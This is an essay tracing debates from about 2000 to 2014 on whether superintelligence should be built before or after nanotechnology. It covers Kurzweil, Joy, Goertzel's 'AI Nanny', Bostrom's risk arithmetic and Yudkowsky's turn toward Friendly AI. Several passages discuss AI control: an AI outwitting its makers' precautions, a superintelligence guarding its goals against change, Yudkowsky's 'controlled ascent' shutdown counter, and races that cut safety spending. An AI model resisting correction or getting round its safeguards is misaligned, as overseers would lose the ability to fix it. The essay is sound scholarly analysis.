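Soviet history partly supports Kurzweil. As he mentions in passing, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly engineered new pathogens. But the treaty was the kind of narrow ban he preferred, and it was a government that broke it. Civilian biology remained legal everywhere, so people working on defenses kept the tools they needed. The case shows that bans can be evaded, but not that a broad ban would be evaded more than a narrow one.

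Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment. He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but he wanted exceptions for probes to other solar systems and for defensive nanobots. The nanobot exception is large, because it would allow people to release self-copying machines into nature, which the guideline is meant to prevent.

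By 2005 the two men's views were much closer. Joy had become a venture capitalist whose firm invested in nanotechnology, and he told Kurzweil that he had never meant to propose broad relinquishment. He wanted to ban self-replicating nanotechnology and to stop scientists from publishing the gene sequences of pathogens. That October the two wrote jointly in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil also expected that governments would sometimes need to monitor the software running inside people's bodies and brains, so he could not consistently reject Joy's plan merely because it required intrusive inspection. His better objection was that the plan would sacrifice useful research.

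### A chain of defences

Kurzweil's alternative was to use each new technology to protect people from the one before it. Engineered viruses were already a threat, and he expected nanobots in the bloodstream to end that threat in the 2020s. Nanobots would bring a greater threat, which he expected "strong AI", his term for AI at or above human level, to end.

To show how fast a nanobot attack could be, Kurzweil estimated that a single nanobot would need about 130 doublings to consume all living matter on Earth. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take three and a half hours, though spreading around the globe would extend that to weeks. In a stealthier attack, the nanobots would first spread thinly, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then multiply everywhere at once. That would take about 50 doublings, or roughly 90 minutes.

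No government could organise a response in 90 minutes, so the defence would have to be in place beforehand, and Kurzweil thought it would eventually have to copy itself too. In an imaginary dialogue in his book, Charles Darwin remarks that such a defence looks like the first stage of the attack, and that a hacker could turn it into the second stage. Kurzweil's character answers that people will have to be careful. Elsewhere Kurzweil points out that nobody would give up their immune system for fear of autoimmune disease. That is a good answer if hostile nanobots are already widespread, but if there are none, the defence itself might introduce the first dangerous ones.

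Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up was the record against computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. Programmers built those defences bit by bit, in response to each new attack. But Kurzweil also said that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks, so the comparison is weakest for the dangers that matter most here.

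Kurzweil treated AI as the last defence in the chain, and he wrote that there would be "no absolute protection against strong AI", because a greater intelligence would always find a way round the precautions of a lesser one. When his character promises that AI will protect people from hostile nanobots, another character adds, "Assuming it's on our side", and Kurzweil's character can only agree. He proposed keeping markets open, so that people could accept or reject each small advance, and fostering liberty and tolerance in society in the hope that AI would absorb them. He expected AI to be so embedded in human bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He admitted that the strategy was vague and far from foolproof.

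Bill Hibbard, who had written on how to design safe AI, asked in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) which of "us" Kurzweil meant, since the rich and powerful would have the technology first. He also noted that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to an open market. He thought Kurzweil was wrong to rule out a technical solution, because designers could try to build an AI with no motive to get round its safeguards. Such AIs could help to detect and eliminate others that broke the rules. This would supply the missing defence, but only after somebody had built a trustworthy AI.

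The value of the chain depends on this last step. Suppose that hostile nanotechnology carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, that AI will arrive ten years after it, and that AI has a 20% chance of being fatal. Humanity then has about a 72% chance of surviving both. If AI arrives after five years instead, that chance rises to 76%, but it falls back to 72% if rushing raises AI's own risk from 20% to 24%.

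The chain also needs the technologies to arrive in the right order. By 2026 AI was far ahead of medical nanobots, so people were approaching AI, the last danger on Kurzweil's list, without the nanobots he had promised as a defence against the first.

### A timetable instead of a race

Unlike Yudkowsky, Kurzweil had no plan for developing AI before nanotechnology, because he thought their arrival dates were largely settled. He believed that technology improves along smooth exponential curves, and that two world wars had not made "the slightest dent" in them. He forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

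Yudkowsky, who in 2002 still wanted to bring the Singularity forward, found this maddening. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, had suggested on a mailing list that Kurzweil was trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that whenever he raised the idea of influencing it, Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil was trying to convince audiences that the Singularity was certain, while the idea of influencing it implied that it might go wrong or never happen without the right action. Yudkowsky also complained that superhuman minds did not speed up progress on Kurzweil's curves. When he asked why AIs thinking a million times faster than people would not accelerate technology, Kurzweil answered that they were another reason to expect computers to keep improving on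 schedule.

The complaint was less fair by 2005, when Kurzweil rejected what he called "passive Singularitarianism" and described the development of defences as "quite clearly a race". He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, chiefly for antiviral drugs and other biological defences, and he wanted regulators to approve treatments faster. These positions are consistent if people can change the timing of particular inventions but not the general trend. He still did not ask anyone to speed up AI for protection, and such a request would have made little sense given his view of the trend.

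### Max More and the cost of lost progress

Kurzweil supported Max More's proactionary principle, which gave opponents of restriction a general rule. More's *The Proactionary Principle* drew on a 2004 Extropy Institute meeting at which Kurzweil was a keynote participant. More opposed the precautionary principle, which Kurzweil summarised as the view that people should not take an action if some scientists see even a small risk of grave harm. In a lecture, More (2006) complained that it is "biased against human creation". He wanted decision-makers to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent as well as the harms it would avoid. One version of *The Proactionary Principle* also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction.

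It is reasonable to count the benefits lost to delay. The burden of proof affects the conclusion more, because nobody can prove how quickly a few more years of research would make AI safer. If those who favour delay have to prove it and cannot, the improvement counts as zero, and under the break-even rule, launching at once is again the better choice.

However, More's rules do not help the argument from protection. He gives "known and proven threats" priority over hypothetical ones, in a passage praised by Econlib (2007), an economics site. Hostile nanobots were as hypothetical as hostile AI, so the rule gives little reason to build AI to protect against them. It gives a better reason to build AI that can cure heart disease. In a 2023 essay, More applied this kind of reasoning to AI itself.

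### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed using AI as a protector while delaying superintelligence. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened this work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would by then have had time to study.

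The proposal splits one dangerous step into two. Suppose launching a superintelligence now has a 40% chance of being fatal to humanity. If the Nanny has a 15% chance of going fatally wrong, and the delay cuts the later danger to 10%, humanity's chance of surviving both steps is about 77% instead of 60%. But if the Nanny is nearly as hard to make safe as a superintelligence, building it first lowers the chance of survival.

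There are reasons to fear that it would be. In a long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) expected the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming one to be well under 16 years. The Nanny might have to keep itself and every rival project from crossing that gap for two centuries. It would also be a world government with total surveillance, which is what Kurzweil thought a broad ban would require. Goertzel's plan is in effect Joy's relinquishment, with a machine checking compliance.

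### The premises, kept and dropped

| Premise | Joy | Kurzweil | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Other dangers are large and lasting | Yes, and AI is one of them | Yes, until the next technology arrives | Yes |
| 2. AI would end or cut them | No | Yes, if it is friendly | Yes, even a limited AI |
| 3. Humanity must face AI's danger | No, people can renounce it | Yes | Yes, but superintelligence can wait |
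| 4. Waiting helps too little | No | Yes, if waiting means a broad ban | No, for superintelligence |
| 5. Effort can bring AI forward | Effort can stop it | Hardly | Yes, for the Nanny |
| 6. The aim | Survival as humans | Growth of intelligence, and lives now | Survival, and lives now |

Without premise 5, Kurzweil's case is an argument against stopping AI but not for speeding it up. His version of premise 6 also makes the last step of the argument look safer than it is. He counted any intelligence that grew out of human civilisation as human, so in his view the gradual replacement of people by machines would not be an extinction. Joy thought such machines "would in no sense be our children".

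Kurzweil himself gave a good counterexample to premise 4. In the 1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they agreed on safety rules, and he reported that the field had followed the rules for thirty years without a known accident. He thought that short, targeted pauses might be necessary again, but he did not propose one for AI, against which he had no other defence.

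## Bostrom on the order of technologies, 2001–2014

Nick Bostrom based his case for early superintelligence on the view that people could change the order in which major technologies arrive, whereas Kurzweil thought their arrival dates were largely settled. Bostrom knew the earlier debates well. In April 2001 he presented a version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute gathering. He thanked Gubrud, Freitas and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments, and wrote that discussions with Joy and others had also improved the paper.

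In the published paper, Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off, a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered germ. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no period for this figure, so it cannot be converted into a yearly risk.

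### Changing the order of inventions

Like Kurzweil, Bostrom expected bans on profitable technologies to be broken. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, he wrote, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanobots could be fatal. People could still influence how fast each technology developed, and possibly which came first. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term, though not the idea, to this paper.

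Superintelligence is hard to place in this scheme because it is both dangerous and protective. Bostrom counted it among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that getting it early would reduce other risks. It could advise governments on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. He expected such a gap because a destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to build than a global defence.

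As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a fatal attack were 2% a year while the world had no defence, shortening the gap from ten years to one would cut the total risk from about 18% to 2%. This assumes that the danger builds up over time, as it might if the attackers were terrorists who needed years to obtain the technology. The reduction would be much smaller if governments went to war as soon as they had the weapons, which was closer to what Gubrud feared.

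Bostrom thought nanotechnology would do little in return to make superintelligence safe, with one main exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than programming an AI, there is a case for developing nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. But he did not regard uploading as safe either. His list of disasters includes an upload that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else, then stops others from doing the same.

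### Two dangers or one

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence built first might remove the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

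If n is the risk of extinction from nanotechnology and s is the risk from superintelligence, the chance of surviving both is (1 − n)(1 − s) when nanotechnology comes first. When superintelligence comes first, the chance is 1 − s, provided that the superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. The second figure is higher whenever n is above zero and s is below one. The argument therefore works even if superintelligence is far more dangerous than nanotechnology, so someone could fear AI greatly and still want it soon.

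However, this reasoning assumes that s is the same in both sequences. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 5% risk, and that a superintelligence built later, after more research, carries a 30% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. Rushing to build superintelligence first improves on this only if its risk stays below 33.5%, so the rush must add less than 3.5 percentage points to that risk. If nanotechnology carries a 20% risk, the limit rises to 14 points. Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate either risk, or how much a rush would add.

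The argument also concerns the order in which technologies arrive, whereas "as soon as possible" concerns dates. As in Beckstead's example, hurrying does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology if superintelligence would arrive first anyway. There is a reason to hurry only if nobody knows when nanotechnology will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next fifty years and carries a 10% risk. Each year of delay then has a 2% chance of letting nanotechnology arrive first, which adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, equivalent to a background hazard of 0.2% a year. By the break-even rule, delaying a superintelligence with a 20% risk for another year of research is worthwhile if that research would cut the risk by more than 0.16 percentage points.

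People could also get the preferred order by holding nanotechnology back. Bostrom (2014), in a July talk titled *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, used nanotechnology funding as an example of reasoning whose conclusion keeps reversing. Nanotechnology has great benefits, so we should fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so perhaps we should not. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will build it, which is a reason to fund it after all. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. Drexler answered that serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and that a project that starts early takes longer, so starting early gives more time to prepare.

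The next step in the chain is the two-sequence argument that superintelligence or worldwide surveillance should precede nanotechnology, so we should oppose funding for nanotechnology. The final step is that opposing it would antagonise the scientists whose help we need with safeguards, so we should work with them instead. Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the reasoning ended there. In this chain, the preferred order is a reason to slow nanotechnology, and AI researchers can go on taking their time. That seems a better policy than rushing AI, if it is possible, but Bostrom doubted that a small group could slow nanotechnology by much.

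### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement, on the impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as those alive now. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. He cited an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could get 10^42 computer operations a second from the energy of one star. Simulating a human mind might take 10^17 operations a second, so each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second. If there were no simulated minds, but ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

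Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, one extra percentage point in its chance of survival is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, bringing the future forward by one year would not justify even a two-in-a-billion increase in the risk of losing it.

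The break-even rule shows the same thing. Let L be the number of years for which a civilisation could flourish if it launched superintelligence now. Each year of delay uses up one of them, so the value of launching at time T is the chance of coming through, W(T), multiplied by (L − T). Waiting is then worthwhile as long as

−p′(T) > (h + 1/(L − T)) × (1 − p(T)).

The new term, 1/(L − T), measures the loss from delay. If L is a billion years, this term is about one billionth a year, a million times smaller than a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The enormous number of lives at stake therefore hardly affects the decision about timing, and on this view speed matters only if it changes the risk.

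Bostrom's two 2003 papers are consistent, because his only reason for wanting superintelligence soon was that it would lower the total risk. But *Astronomical Waste* rules out some other reasons for haste, such as curing diseases or ending poverty a few years sooner. On the impersonal view, these benefits cannot justify even a tiny increase in the chance of extinction. Later writers have mostly drawn on this part of the paper. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people now typically use the phrase for the cost of extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.

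The conclusion depends on counting distant lives at close to full value. Bostrom thought it could withstand some discounting of the future, and noted that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral goods. In a note to his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), he worked out the effect of discounting as economists ordinarily do, which adds the yearly discount rate to the background hazard. With a hazard of 0.1% and an AI risk of 20%, a 3% discount rate raises the yearly improvement in safety needed to justify waiting from 0.08 percentage points to about 2.5. An economist who discounts the future could therefore favor an earlier date for AI than a utilitarian who doesn't, even if they agree on the risks.

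### The interests of people now alive

On the person-affecting view, an action is judged by its effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of it. Bostrom first assumed that nobody then alive would live to enjoy the settled galaxies. In that case, extinction would deprive some six billion people of perhaps 40 years of life on average. He thought this was a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

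But he did not think people could safely rule out living to see the benefits. Forecasts of technology are so unreliable that he thought it unwarranted to give the necessary breakthroughs less than, say, a 1% chance of coming in time. Even a small chance could be worth a great deal, because the reward might be billions of years of excellent life. A person who wants this reward does not get it if humanity reaches the stars after they die. They must therefore balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to favour speed that is absent from the impersonal view.

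Bostrom had already noted an extreme implication of this reasoning in 2002. If a good future had to include most of the people then alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would count as an existential disaster, unless some other technology kept them alive. The 150,000 daily deaths would be part of that disaster. He left open whether a good future had to include most of those people.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives an example in which 1% of the people now alive die each year and the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. He reckons that bringing it forward by one year might justify raising the risk to 21%. The exact limit is 20.8%, because the people saved from dying that year would still have to survive the arrival of superintelligence. On the impersonal view, justifying an extra percentage point of risk would require bringing superintelligence forward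 by millions of years.

But the people alive just before the launch might not want to go ahead. Deaths are concentrated among the old and frail, so most people have much less than a 1% chance of dying in the next year. If another year of research would cut the risk by one percentage point, they would do better to wait. Bostrom pointed out that a population that voted on the question every year could postpone superintelligence forever, even if everyone agreed that it should arrive at some point. In practice, he expected coordination failures, among other things, to prevent this.

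*Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, points out another limit. If medicine gains even a modest chance of greatly extending people's lives without superintelligence, people with this outlook should fear existential risk again, because they would have far more years to lose in a disaster and much less to gain from hurrying.

### What more time would buy

In 2014 Bostrom still thought superintelligence should come before technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. But in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* he wrote that arguments for getting it sooner are based on the assumption that it would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. He now gave several reasons to think the danger would fall considerably over a few decades.

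Bostrom's main reason for preferring that superintelligence arrive later was that this would leave more time for progress on what he called the control problem, how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its creators intend. People had only recently recognised the problem, and most of the best ideas were no more than about ten years old. He thought that research might go on improving them for decades, or for a century if the problem was very hard, and he saw this as a strong argument against a very early arrival. More time might also allow countries to cooperate better and people to reason better about global risks, although he said that the strength of this point depended on how optimistic one was about such trends.

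Bostrom then used the distinction between state risks and step risks to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the benefits. He wrote that running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger, and that if the arrival of superintelligence is a step of that kind, what matters is how well people have prepared. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed at its present level. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk and might make later steps much safer.

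This comparison is about slowing technology in general. Delaying AI alone could be more dangerous, because engineered viruses or nanomachines might arrive in the meantime. The low risk in a world where all technology has stopped advancing is therefore not a reliable guide to the risk from other sources during a pause in AI. The same chapter has material for a better estimate, since it treats future technologies as the main dangers that superintelligence could prevent.

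Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, questioned the low estimate for a different reason. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard. This step is known as the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, something probably stops civilisations like ours. A hostile superintelligence is an unlikely cause, because it would probably spread visibly itself. This would make other dangers, including unknown ones, more worrying than Bostrom thought.

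Commenters on the post replied that an AI could destroy its makers without going on to colonise space, and that the known dangers did not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. The hard step may also lie far in the past. In 2002 Bostrom had listed the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells as candidates for this step, and concluded that the argument could reveal little about humanity's prospects. Amodei's objection is a reason to be more uncertain about the background hazard, but does not give a figure for it.

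Bostrom thought extra years would help more against some dangers than others. He imagined a future weapon that would give every war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation for good. Nations would need time to learn to live in peace before it arrived, and greater intelligence might not help them learn much faster. The control problem, by contrast, seemed to call mainly for foresight and theory. Success would depend on how much good thinking people had done before AI was launched, so ten productive years could help more than thirty idle ones. He tentatively favoured enhancing human intelligence even if it also made AI arrive sooner.

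Bostrom was more doubtful about faster computers, because they would make AI arrive sooner and make it easier to build by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked. In 2000, Yudkowsky had asked for nanocomputers for that purpose. Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable on the impersonal view, unless other existential risks, or the risk of conflict after the arrival of superintelligence, turned out to be extremely large.

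He also applied the two-sequence argument to uploading, which he had once treated as an exception and now called whole brain emulation. If emulations come first, people may still have to face AI afterwards. If the risk from emulation is p₁ and the risk from the later AI is p₂, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. With risks of 10% and 20%, the total is 28%, so going straight to AI is safer if its risk is below 28%. Emulations might make the later step safer, because a team of them, running 100,000 times faster than people, could do 50,000 years of thinking in a six-month lead. But research on emulation might produce an AI that used some of the brain's methods without having human motives. Bostrom thought that developing emulation first was attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about people's ability to handle AI directly.

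### Great care and great haste

The 2003 paper gives good reasons for care. Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the result might be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing its goals. A friendly superintelligence would want to stay friendly, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips would protect that goal for the same reason, so its makers might not get a second attempt.

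A builder can combine care with haste by launching superintelligence as soon as it is safe enough. The launch date then depends on the slower of two projects, making AI powerful and making it safe. Suppose the power will be available in 20 years and the safety methods in 30. A careful builder will launch in 30 years. If extra funding makes the power available in 10 years, the careful builder still has to wait until year 30, but a reckless one has 20 years in which to launch first instead of 10. Only faster work on safety brings the careful launch forward. Speeding up AI would help if safety researchers needed more powerful systems to study, but Bostrom did not make that argument in 2003.

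Competition makes the combination even harder. *Superintelligence* describes a model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence, and whatever they spend on safety slows them down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium every team spends nothing on safety. Larger differences in ability reduce the danger, while more competitors increase it, as does better information, on average, about how the teams are doing. A team that hurries to forestall nanotechnology can set off this race even if its motives are good. Bostrom's preferred remedy was collaboration, including an early commitment to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

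His views on the other premises changed less. In 2002 he had written that people would have to face superintelligence. By 2014 he relied on a conditional version, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide if research does not effectively stop. He stressed that research might stop and that, even if it continued, people could influence when a technology arrived, who built it and in what circumstances. He also observed that scientists often call cuts to their funding futile because someone else will do the work, but almost never make that argument when offered more funding.

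Bostrom also became more specific about how superintelligence would end other dangers. In 2003 he had suggested that it could develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. Such weapons might end the risk of nuclear war, but the prospect of them might also start one. In the later book he wrote that superintelligence would remove the dangers of war and arms races at least if it formed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. If several rival superintelligences emerged instead, those dangers might remain, and an early launch might remove only part of the risk it was supposed to remove.

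## Why the Singularity Institute stopped trying to speed up AI, 2001–2026

The Singularity Institute was founded to build superintelligence soon, but it was changing its mind when Bostrom published his argument for doing so in 2003. The institute, now called MIRI, later wrote that its founders had wanted speed "on the assumption that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality" (MIRI, 2024). If that were true, nobody would have to design an AI's values, and time spent trying would be wasted.

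Yudkowsky had sounded less certain in March 1999, when he gave even odds that superintelligent beings would treat people well. But in a December 2004 mailing list message, he described his old mistake as a belief in their "inevitable benevolence". He blamed it partly on his upbringing. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, got used to arguing against it, and then applied the same argument to AIs, where it failed.

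### Friendliness as a design task

Yudkowsky took the first step away from that assumption in June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something programmers had to build. He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that make plans in the real world and act to benefit people rather than harm them. He assumed that programmers could not hold a much more intelligent system by force or rely on it believing something false, so it would have to want to stay friendly, even as it rewrote itself.

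One of Yudkowsky's safeguards, "controlled ascent", addresses the risk that an AI improving its own code might change faster than its programmers can check. A counter records how many improvements the AI has made since they last looked. In his example, after 50,000 unchecked improvements the AI's own goals make further growth slightly undesirable, and it calls the programmers. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. If its goals don't make it do so, ordinary code forces the shutdown at 51,050. But he wanted any such slowdown to be brief, so that a careful project would not lose its lead to a careless one.

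He still wanted to be quick, for three reasons. One was that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so AI was the better problem to face first. Bostrom made a similar argument two years later.

The second reason was new. Yudkowsky expected computers to keep getting faster, which he thought would let less clever people build an AI without making it any easier to work out how to make one friendly. In 2001 only a genius could have built an AI, and he hoped such a person would also understand friendliness. Later any good programmer might manage it, and eventually someone might do it by accident. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was shortly after computers first became powerful enough.

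In terms of the break-even rule, this means that p, the chance that a launch is fatal, rises while people wait. That is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made in 1999, when he assumed only that waiting would not help. But it leaves out the progress that researchers could make in the meantime. The difficulty of inventing a theory of friendliness may not depend on computing power, but people who start with ten years of other people's work have less left to invent. Whether p rises or falls depends on whether computing power or this research advances faster, and Yudkowsky did not estimate the speed of either.

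His third reason was a prediction that friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful team would hardly be slower than a reckless one. The exception was a world with so much computing power that people could evolve minds by trial and error. Friendliness would then be most of the work, and any project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

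Yudkowsky rejected Joy's call for relinquishment because it required a "we" that did not exist. He argued that anyone who thought the world could give up computing technology should first show that it could give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also argued that a partial ban would leave AI to states and factions that cared less about safety. He warned that people who find every existential risk equally unacceptable might prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of facing none, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option carries a total risk of 85.5%, more than four times the second. But the comparison depends on his assumption, which MIRI later rejected, that a careful builder would face a 20% risk and the people building AI under a ban would face 90%.

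He was little more hopeful about regulation. He thought Congress would pass something like Asimov's laws of robotics, and that no court could check whether a team understood the design principles or had only written code that appeared to follow them. He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one likes and speeding it up. This needed no political majority, and the institute was already doing it.

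### What changed in late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he gave up this position. In late 2002 he looked back at AI proposals he had made in 1997 and concluded that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He had never had code ready to run, but he did not accept this as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it.

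This came more than a year after a long book on making AI friendly. He explained that he had made his earlier concessions without fully absorbing them. He had first admitted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but still believed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He then accepted that AI needed to be made friendly, without really believing that he could fail. The 2001 book therefore added the work of making AI friendly to his plan but did not change the schedule.

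Yudkowsky's new reasoning began with how few possible designs for a mind would be good for people. A programmer who does not know what a design will do has no reason to expect it to be one of those few. When he said this to others who wanted to build AI, they asked how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery, as if their own ignorance improved their odds.

Yudkowsky also saw that his old arguments had only compared options. He had argued that a fast AI project was better than waiting for nanowar, and that his team would be better than its rivals, but the best available project could still kill everyone. He wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve". In 2004 he put it more bluntly: "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing." A project has to be good enough to succeed, which he thought was a much harder standard to meet.

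Finally, he concluded that someone that ignorant should refuse to go ahead until they know positively that it is safe. This meant admitting that he was not ready to write code, which he found hard because other AI researchers respected people who had code, or at least a plan to write some.

The new view of the odds was enough to overturn the 1999 case, even for someone who feared nanotechnology as much as before. His figures that year were a 5.7% annual background hazard and a 50% chance that AI would be fatal. On those figures, a year's delay was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of fatal AI by at least 2.9 percentage points. If that chance starts at 99%, a year's delay has to lower it by only about 0.06 points. The longest delay that could be worthwhile, assuming it ended in perfectly safe AI, rises from 12 years to about 80.

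The rule about safe ground is harder to defend by the same arithmetic, since it ignores the danger of waiting. Suppose the hazard from other dangers is 5.7% a year, the danger from AI starts at 99%, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI danger each year. Launching after about ten years, when the AI danger has fallen to 36%, gives humanity a 36% chance of survival. Waiting until the AI danger is 1% takes about 44 years and lowers that chance to about 8%, because something else will probably have destroyed humanity by then. Yudkowsky's best reply would be that the danger from AI does not shrink so smoothly. If nearly every slightly wrong design is as deadly as a completely wrong one, a half-finished theory is worth almost nothing, and there is no point in launching before it is complete.

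Yudkowsky had abandoned the fourth of the six premises, because he now thought that AI was not worth having until people knew how to make it safe. He kept premise 3, that humanity must face AI sooner or later, and he still believed that a friendly superintelligence would end the other dangers. By 2004 he had also changed the aim in premise 6 from the survival of intelligence alone to saving "humane life". He spoke of preventing an AI from turning the Solar System into paperclips, an outcome that would not have been a complete failure by his definition of 2000.

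Readers of the 2008 essay raised an objection that recurred in later years. One of them, whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, thought it risky to solve friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, expected friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, so a team that worked in this order would probably lose the race. The commenter answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This addresses the worry about losing, at least for a builder who has no safe design. But Legg had also warned that people who work on safety without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. The commenter partly agreed and suggested that people working on safety study how to build AI to learn about safety.

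### A race against other AIs

The institute still saw itself in a race, but now against unsafe AI instead of nanotechnology. In the 2004 message Yudkowsky wrote that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", meaning an AI that suddenly improves itself far beyond human control. He thought building such an AI was hard, but easier than building a Friendly one.

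The break-even rule can be extended to include this rival. If g is the yearly chance that someone else launches a fatal AI, a careful team should wait as long as each year of delay lowers its own danger, p, by more than (h + g)(1 − p), where h is the yearly background hazard. If p is 20% and h is 0.2%, a year's delay has to lower p by 0.16 percentage points when there are no rivals. If g is 5%, it has to lower p by about 4.2 points. A team that believes it has many reckless competitors therefore has almost as much reason to hurry as Yudkowsky had in 1999, even if it no longer worries about nanowar.

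Yudkowsky returned to nanotechnology in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, written for an academic collection that Bostrom co-edited. He thought that which technology should come first depended on whether either would help people deal with the other, not on which was more dangerous. A Friendly AI would help considerably with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would provide enormous computing power, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. Like Bostrom, he added that people who survived nanotechnology would still have to face AI.

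All else being equal, he still wanted AI to come first, but only if it was Friendly AI. In 2000 he had hoped that nanocomputers would let him force a seed AI into existence, but now he counted anything that increased computing power as a harm. He also still preferred speeding up good technologies, because one group can do that alone, while slowing a technology requires most people to agree and stopping it requires nearly everyone to agree.

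The institute took much the same position two years later. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI could help to eradicate diseases and "avert long-term nuclear risks". They argued that these benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI would give, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They therefore promoted developing AI that would keep its good motives as it improved itself. Protection from other dangers was still part of the case for AI, but it was now one benefit among several and no longer a reason to build AI by a certain date.

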